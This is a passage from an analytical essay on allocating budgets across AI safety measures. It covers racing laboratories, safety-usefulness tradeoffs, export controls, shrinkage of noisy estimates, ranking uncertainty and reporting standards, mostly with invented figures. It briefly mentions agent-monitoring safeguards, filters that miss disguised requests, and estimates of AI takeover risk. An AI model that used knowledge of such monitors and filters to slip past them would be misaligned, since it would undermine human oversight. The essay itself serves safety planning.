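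Percentage points are the relevant scale for a budget because they measure the harm averted. The same sacrifice by customers averts 2.1 times as much expected harm when the initial probability is 75% as when it is 25%. If harm averted rose in proportion to the initial probability, it would avert three times as much. At low probabilities, it hardly matters whether relative effects are applied to the probability or the hazard. If the initial probability is 5%, Gan's schedule lowers it to 2.6%, a relative fall of 48%, which is almost the same as the fall in hazard. A bank can therefore safely use relative effects for incidents that are rare in each session, but a funder comparing catastrophe estimates of 10% and 60% should convert them to hazards first.

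### How rivals change the effect

The allocation model covers one laboratory and leaves out how others respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, but gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier and a better chance of winning the market. They complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%.

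Competition also weakens safety measures that don't restrict speed. Suppose each month of safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept their pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because each step forward is now safer, they raise the share of computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. An estimate that assumed a constant speed would overstate the benefit by about a third. Attackers who adapt to a filter cause a similar error, but here it is the laboratories the measure is meant to make safer that adapt.

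Any description of the setting should therefore include the number of competitors. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. The exact figures are not very reliable, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed.

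A safety rule can lower the risk from one country while raising global risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the global probability. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when the follower has very capable models of its own and can catch up. A government that counted only domestic risk would rank the ceiling too high.

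### Laboratories with different safety budgets

In Gan's main model a regulator enforces the allocation, but in practice laboratories decide how much usefulness to give up for safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, distinguishes two ways of influencing laboratories. One is to improve safety technology, so that a laboratory gets more safety for the same loss of usefulness. The other is to increase the laboratory's safety budget, which is the amount of usefulness it will give up.

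The value of making a safety measure less burdensome, or of persuading a laboratory to sacrifice more usefulness for safety, depends on how much usefulness the laboratory is already willing to give up. In an invented example, a filter reduces a model's usefulness by 1% and removes 20% of the risk. Strict permission limits reduce usefulness by 6% and remove 50% of the risk. Together they reduce usefulness by 7% and remove 60% of the risk. Each laboratory chooses the measures that remove the most risk without exceeding the loss of usefulness it will accept. Researchers then either halve the loss caused by the permission limits or persuade the laboratory to give up one more percentage point of usefulness.

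| Laboratory's safety budget | Risk removed now | Extra risk removed if the limits cost half as much | Extra risk removed if the budget grows by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of usefulness | 0% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 3% of usefulness | 20% | 30 points | 0 points |
| 6% of usefulness | 50% | 10 points | 10 points |

A funder who studied only the middle laboratory would pay for research into cheaper permission limits and see no value in persuasion. A funder who studied only the least willing laboratory would reach the opposite conclusion. An average across all three laboratories would not show this difference.

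Laboratories may have small safety budgets for different reasons. Redwood Research describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety advocate's beliefs but fears that a less careful competitor will catch up. Cheaper measures help such a developer directly. A longer lead also helps, because the developer can spend more time on safety, although the lead shrinks as discoveries spread to rivals. In the other case, "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risk but will make some concessions, for instance to valuable employees who threaten to leave. New evidence of danger can enlarge the budget if the developer and safety advocates disagree about facts, but may do little if they disagree about values.

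Few public figures show what laboratories give up for safety. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to the alignment of superintelligent systems over four years. He also cites Anthropic's estimate, based on approximate labels, that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. These figures do not show which company is more willing to give up computing power for safety, because the first is a promise about a fixed stock and the second is a snapshot of use.

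Redwood Research also explains that the model fails when a company is under pressure from regulators, outside assessors or the public. The model assumes that a developer chooses the measures that add the most safety per unit of lost usefulness, as judged by the person using the model, but a company under pressure will choose whatever satisfies those groups. For example, if a regulator can easily check that a filter exists but not whether permission limits work, the company may install the filter even if the limits would remove more risk with less loss of usefulness. An advocate in this situation has to consider how easily outsiders can verify a measure and who supports it, as well as its cost-effectiveness.

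A legal ceiling on total risk would avoid this problem, because a company could meet it with the most efficient measures available. Redwood Research doubts that governments will impose one. It expects laboratories to run an annual risk of AI takeover of around 10% or 20%, and thinks a government that believed those numbers would demand far more drastic action.

### Why an estimate needs a date

Some measures lose value even if the laboratory, the law and the attackers' intentions stay the same. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models attempts to keep a dangerous AI capability away from people who might misuse it. Each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. After a leading laboratory demonstrates the capability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors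 then find it worth acquiring, and policing them may eventually cost more than governments can sustain.

Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise the cost of acquisition, so they deter only those actors for whom the extra cost is decisive. Suppose there are 100 hostile groups, and the most they would pay for a capability ranges evenly from nothing to $100 million. Controls double the price at a cost to the government of $100 million a year. (All of these figures are invented.)

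| Year | Price without controls | Groups that would buy without controls | Groups that buy despite controls | Share deterred | Government cost per group deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80m | 20 | 0 | 100% | $5m |
| 2 | $40m | 60 | 20 | 67% | $2.5m |
| 3 | $20m | 80 | 60 | 25% | $5m |
| 4 | $10m | 90 | 80 | 11% | $10m |

The controls' relative effect falls every year, but their cost-effectiveness improves in year 2, because many more groups want the capability, and worsens after that. An alternative measure that costs $4 million per group deterred would rank below the controls in year 2 and above them in every other year. If enforcement became more expensive as the number of interested groups grew, the controls would be even less cost-effective in the later years.

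Sytsma concludes that access controls delay misuse for a limited time. Governments can extend the delay by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly with the number of actors. They should also use the delay to restrict whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with an AI capability. For a biological weapon, that might mean materials and equipment, which could stay scarce after capable models have become cheap. An estimate of the value of access controls should therefore account for how others use the delay, because the controls may otherwise only postpone the harm.

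International agreements can become harder to enforce in a similar way. In Gan's model, two countries pause the development of more capable AI and pay to monitor each other. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if the lagging country cheats, it can catch up with the leader sooner. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. The leader then has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating.

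In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement never worth making. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is longer than the agreement in this example would be worth keeping, even with the cheaper monitoring.

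## Turning uncertain, setting-dependent estimates into a budget

The simplest way to spend a safety budget, funding measures in order from the highest estimate down, works badly when the estimates are noisy or come from different settings. Statisticians, health researchers and charity evaluators have developed better rules, but most require information that funders of AI safety often lack.

### Shrink noisy estimates before ranking them

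A funder that picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than it expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. Suppose three measures are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average, or by about 2 if there are 30 measures.

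The problem shrinks only slowly as the real differences between options grow. When the true values are one standard error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, but it is still too high by 0.54 standard errors on average, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper gave this average overestimate as 0.22.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't make the decision bad. If all the estimates are equally noisy, a funder should still choose the highest one but expect less from it. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 15 well-tested charity programmes and 15 speculative ones that were equally good on average but whose estimates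 had errors four times as large. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing the well-tested programme with the highest estimate instead would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards a prior expectation and moves noisier estimates further. The calculation is the same as for partial pooling, except that the prior mean replaces the average across countries and the prior standard deviation replaces the spread of true effects between countries.

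Suppose measures of a certain kind avert 4 units of harm per $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A funder is comparing a research project with permission limits for an agent:

| Measure | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on the estimate (w) | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 10 | 10 | 0.08 | 4.5 |
| Permission limits | 6 | 2 | 0.69 | 5.4 |

The weight on the research project's estimate is 3² ÷ (3² + 10²), or 0.08. The order reverses because the estimate of 10 is too noisy to provide much information about the project. But the result also depends on the prior. The research project would return to first place if the prior's standard deviation were above about 6.6 or its mean were above about 5.5. A funder therefore needs to justify the prior to justify the new order.

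### Where a prior could come from

The best source for a prior is a large number of similar tests. Meta runs many randomised trials of product changes, and tends to overestimate the effects of the ones it chooses to launch. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a prior based on data, and adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment.

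A laboratory that tests many safeguards could do something similar. Suppose its estimates for 50 classifiers have a standard deviation of 5, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. The variance of the estimates is 25, and random error accounts for 16 of that. The remaining 9 comes from true differences between the classifiers, which gives a standard deviation of 3. The laboratory would need to include the classifiers it rejected, because a prior based only on successful ones would be too optimistic.

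Funders of research and field-building have no comparable record. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the lack of such a record makes shrinkage unworkable for most choices philanthropists face. Few programmes have both a forecast and a precisely measured result. Treating all outcomes as equally likely, or writing an intuition down as a probability distribution, does not supply the missing evidence. The analyst recommends checking whether an option looks good under several models.

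GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) warned donors against relying on explicit formulas. GiveWell now mostly discounts doubtful inputs instead of shrinking the final estimate. For example, one trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their incomes as adults. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect because the result was unreplicated and seemed implausibly large. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that people can judge whether a rise in income is plausible more easily than whether a cost-effectiveness ratio is. An analyst of AI safeguards could likewise discount a classifier's success rate if the attackers in the test had no chance to adapt.

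GiveWell admits that nobody knows whether these discounts make the estimates more accurate, because it usually cannot observe the true values. titotal also doubts that the discounts are enough, because GiveWell judges each programme separately and does not correct for having selected the best ones. But correcting several times for the same uncertainty would go too far. One critic, Noah Haber, suggested ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of their possible results. If a funder did this after shrinkage, it would penalise the research project twice for the same noise. The project would fall from 4.5 to 2.1, and the permission limits from 5.4 to 4.0.

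Shrinkage therefore makes most sense for safeguards with many comparable tests. For a research grant, a funder can try several plausible priors and see whether the ranking of the options changes. If it does, the funder does not know which option is better, and a more elaborate calculation with the same information will not help.

### Report how certain the order is

After shrinkage, the research project still has a 39% chance of being better than the permission limits, if the remaining errors are independent and normally distributed. A list that puts the limits first doesn't show this. Rankings are often very uncertain even when the data are good. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for measuring uncertainty in rankings, gives an example using international school mathematics scores, where the United Kingdom's true place could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Places near the top and bottom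 were more certain, so a ranking may identify the worst options even if it can't order those in the middle.

One alternative is to report the probability that each option is the best. Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, show how this can mislead, using data on ten diabetes treatments. Pioglitazone had a 23% chance of being the best and metformin 15%, but metformin was slightly more likely to be among the best three (67% against 64%). Pioglitazone's estimate was slightly better but much less precise, which left more room for it to be either very good or very bad.

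The probability of ranking first also ignores how much better the top option is. A filter might have a 60% chance of averting 6 units of harm and otherwise avert nothing, while a permission limit always averts 5. The filter ranks first 60% of the time but averts only 3.6 units on average, so a funder who wants to avert the most expected harm should choose the limit.

Broad tiers avoid overstating small differences. In *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria*, Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to choose in advance the smallest difference that would justify preferring one treatment. Their method treats two treatments as tied if the estimated difference is smaller than that, or if the confidence interval includes important differences in both directions. If a funder of AI safety considers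 differences below 1 unit per $1 million unimportant, the research project and the permission limits belong in the same tier because they are only 0.9 units apart.

Tiers need arbitrary boundaries, however. If three measures score 6.0, 5.2 and 4.4, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. If everything else is equal, a funder who can afford only one of two tied measures should still choose the one with the higher shrunken estimate. Because the two are tied, though, practical considerations, such as whether the funder can cancel the measure later, may reasonably decide between them.

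A funder that plans to support only three measures mainly needs to know how certain the top three places in the ranking are. *Precision of Treatment Hierarchy* (2025) proposes a single number for the certainty of a whole ranking, which researchers can also calculate for the top three alone. But Rücker and Schwarzer found that summary scores for individual treatments had no major advantage over confidence intervals. A published ranking should therefore at least have a confidence interval beside each estimate.

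### Rank within settings, then compare the next dollar

A company with a chat service and an agent service should first rank the measures for each service separately, using estimates adjusted to that service. It can then divide its money by comparing what the next dollar would achieve in each. The returns usually fall as spending rises, as they did in the African HIV programmes. In this invented example, the company has $5 million:

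| Spending on the service | Harm averted, chat | Harm averted, agent |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 40 | 30 |
| Second $1 million | 25 | 12 |
| Third $1 million | 15 | 8 |
| Fourth $1 million | 10 | 5 |
| Fifth $1 million | 6 | 3 |

The five best uses of $1 million avert 40, 30, 25, 15 and 12 units, so the company should spend $3 million on chat and $2 million on the agent. This averts 122 units, compared with 96 if it spends everything on chat, where the first million averts the most. If the company could divide its money into very small amounts, it would move money between the services until the last dollar averted the same amount in both.

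Estimates for later spending must account for overlap with measures already funded. Suppose one filter catches 80% of harmful requests and another catches 70%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 20% × 30% = 6% and catch 94%, so the second filter adds 14 percentage points. If the second filter catches only requests the first already catches, it adds nothing. At best, it catches everything the first misses and adds 20 points.

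With 1,000 harmful requests a year and a price of $70,000, the second filter would cost $100 per request caught on its own. Behind the first filter, it would cost at least $350 per request caught, and $500 if the two filters' failures were independent. Classifiers trained on similar data may miss the same disguised requests, so the cost could be higher still. The company should test the second filter on requests that got past the first, much as Chiu and colleagues recalculated the value of each HIV programme when added to those already chosen.

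Some measures are worth more together. A monitor that detects dangerous behaviour by an agent is useless if nobody responds to its warnings, and the people hired to respond can do little without a monitor. If the company compared each purchase separately, it would buy neither, so it should evaluate such measures as a package.

A harder problem is that few funders know how returns fall as spending rises. They must also agree on how to weigh different harms before they can move money from, say, fraud prevention to biosecurity. Funders that can't agree may have to set a budget for each type of harm first and compare returns only within it.

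Zvi warns that funders who consider only what the next dollar achieves also reward organisations for putting their most valuable work at risk. Suppose a group has enough money for its best project and asks for help with a weaker one. Such a funder will value the grant at what the weaker project achieves. But if the group spends its own money on the weaker project first, the funder will pay for the best one. Funders can avoid this by judging an organisation's whole programme and giving some money for past achievements.

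### Pay for information that could change the choice

Sometimes the best use of part of a budget is to find out which setting the funder is in. Suppose a bank does not know whether most harm will come from chat requests (setting X) or from its agent's actions (setting Y), and considers the two equally likely. It can afford one of two measures:

| Measure | Harm averted in X | Harm averted in Y | Average |
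|---|---|---|---|
| P: classifier | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Q: permission limits | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the bank has to choose without knowing the setting, it should buy P and expect to avert 5 units. If it knew the setting, it would buy P in X and Q in Y, and avert (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 on average. A study that takes a tenth of the budget would lower this to 6.3 if returns are linear, which is still more than 5. The bank could spend up to about 29% of its budget on a perfect study and still do at least as well as it would by buying P immediately.

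A real study would sometimes identify the wrong setting. If this one were right 80% of the time, the bank would avert about 5.5 units after paying for it. The study would have to be right more than 68% of the time to be worth a tenth of the budget. If Q averted only 1 unit in Y, the study would be worthless however accurate it was, because P would be better in both settings and the bank would buy P whatever the result.

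GiveWell uses a related method to decide what to research. It plans to give a low and a high value for each important input, marking the 25th and 75th percentiles of what its researchers believe. In its simplified model of a campaign to distribute mosquito nets in Uganda, the nets are 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, with a range from 7 to 27. The malaria death rate among young children is 0.6%, with a range from 0.3% to 0.9%, which can change the estimated number of children saved by half in either direction. The share of malaria deaths that nets prevent ranges only from 45% to 58%. Better local data on deaths would therefore improve the estimate more than another trial of the nets. Similarly, many AI deployments may have better evidence on how well a safeguard performs than on how much harm would occur without it.

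The calculation leaves out the benefit lost by waiting, which is large when models and attackers change quickly. If waiting for the perfect study reduced the benefit by a fifth, the result would fall from 6.3 to about 5.0, and the bank would gain almost nothing by waiting. It might do better to buy P now and record which incidents P fails to stop, so that it can switch later. The bank also has to guess how likely each setting is before it can value the study, and Coverage Critic's doubts about invented probabilities apply to that guess too.

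### Diversify when estimates share an assumption

Funding several projects gives little protection against failure if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose three research projects, each costing $1 million, can reduce harm only if researchers can detect a model's intentions from its internal activations. There is a 60% chance that they can, in which case each project averts 10 units of harm. A funder who supports all three averts 18 units on average but has a 40% chance of averting nothing. If the projects depended on three independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being true, the chance of averting nothing would be only 6.4%.

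The funder could replace one of the projects with permission limits that avert 5 units in either case. This lowers the average from 18 to 17 but guarantees at least 5 units. A government that must provide basic protection might accept the lower average, but a funder who wants to avert as much harm as possible on average would not.

An error that raises all three estimates equally does not change which project comes first, but it can put all of them above the permission limits. titotal notes that correlated errors weaken the optimizer's curse, so an analyst who assumes that errors are independent will shrink the estimates too much.

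American AI policy offers an example of a shared bet. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft federal law that would have strengthened safety rules for advanced AI in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups opposed it, partly because they expected a better deal later. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks each group's decision was reasonable but that the movement as a whole has committed too heavily to one strategy. Employees who become rich when their AI companies go public will find few groups in Washington with a different strategy. A donor who split money among groups with the same strategy would not be diversifying much.

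Small funders have a good reason not to diversify, because the mix of all funding matters more than the mix of their own. If other donors already spend $90 million on research and $10 million on permission limits, a funder with $100,000 can hardly change that balance and should give the whole amount to the option where an extra $100,000 averts the most harm. Zvi reasoned similarly as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, when he gave talent development lower priority partly because he expected others to support it.

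This reply depends on knowing what others will fund. If every donor leaves talent development to somebody else, nobody pays for it. It also does not apply to a funder as large as Coefficient Giving, whose own grants make up much of the total. Such a funder has to diversify because the best opportunities in any one area will run out.

### How public rankings change behaviour

A public ranking of safety measures influences which ones developers work on. If funders reward the number of harmful requests blocked, developers have a reason to build filters instead of improving their response to incidents, which is harder to measure. Zvi argues that the best opportunities that are easy to explain probably already have funding, and that donors should look for good work that they understand and others overlook. A donor who relies on a public list is unlikely to find such work.

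Many funders may also follow the same ranking. In the example above, if five funders each gave $1 million to chat safeguards because the ranking put those first, they would avert 96 units in total. If they coordinated, the same money would avert 122. In politics, additional money may even do harm. Leicht warns that too much money going visibly to a few groups can provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject.

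Keeping rankings private would not solve these problems, because funders would still compare options and overestimate the ones that look best. titotal points out that this also happens when people rank by gut feeling. It would be more useful for a public list to show frequently updated figures for how much more money each measure can use well and how much others have promised. Participants on Lightcone Commons already draw curves that record the first figure.

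### What a comparable estimate should report

None of these rules works if readers cannot tell what an estimate measures. At a minimum, they need six things, shown here for an invented classifier:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Developer, model, sector, form of access, users, attackers and existing safeguards | A bank's customer chat service, using a hosted model that has no tools |
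| Comparator | What would happen without the measure | The model's own refusals and the supplier's filter stay in place |
| Date | When the test took place and which versions it used | March 2026, with the model and classifier versions named |
| Outcome | The harm counted, in its original units and for each type of case | Account details leaked: 40 fewer cases a year, 35 from plain requests and 5 from disguised ones |
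| Full cost | Computing, staff time, testing, delay and false refusals, with quantities separate from prices | $200,000 a year, including 1,500 hours of review and 9,000 false refusals |
| Uncertainty | A range, the reason for it and any discount already applied | 20 to 70 fewer cases (25th to 75th percentile), based on one test, with no shrinkage |

With the results for each type of case, another firm can apply the transport formula to its own mix of requests. The note about discounts keeps readers from shrinking an estimate that its producer has already shrunk. Readers can assume a wide range if none is given, but they can't guess which safeguards were already running, so an estimate without a comparator should stay out of the ranking.
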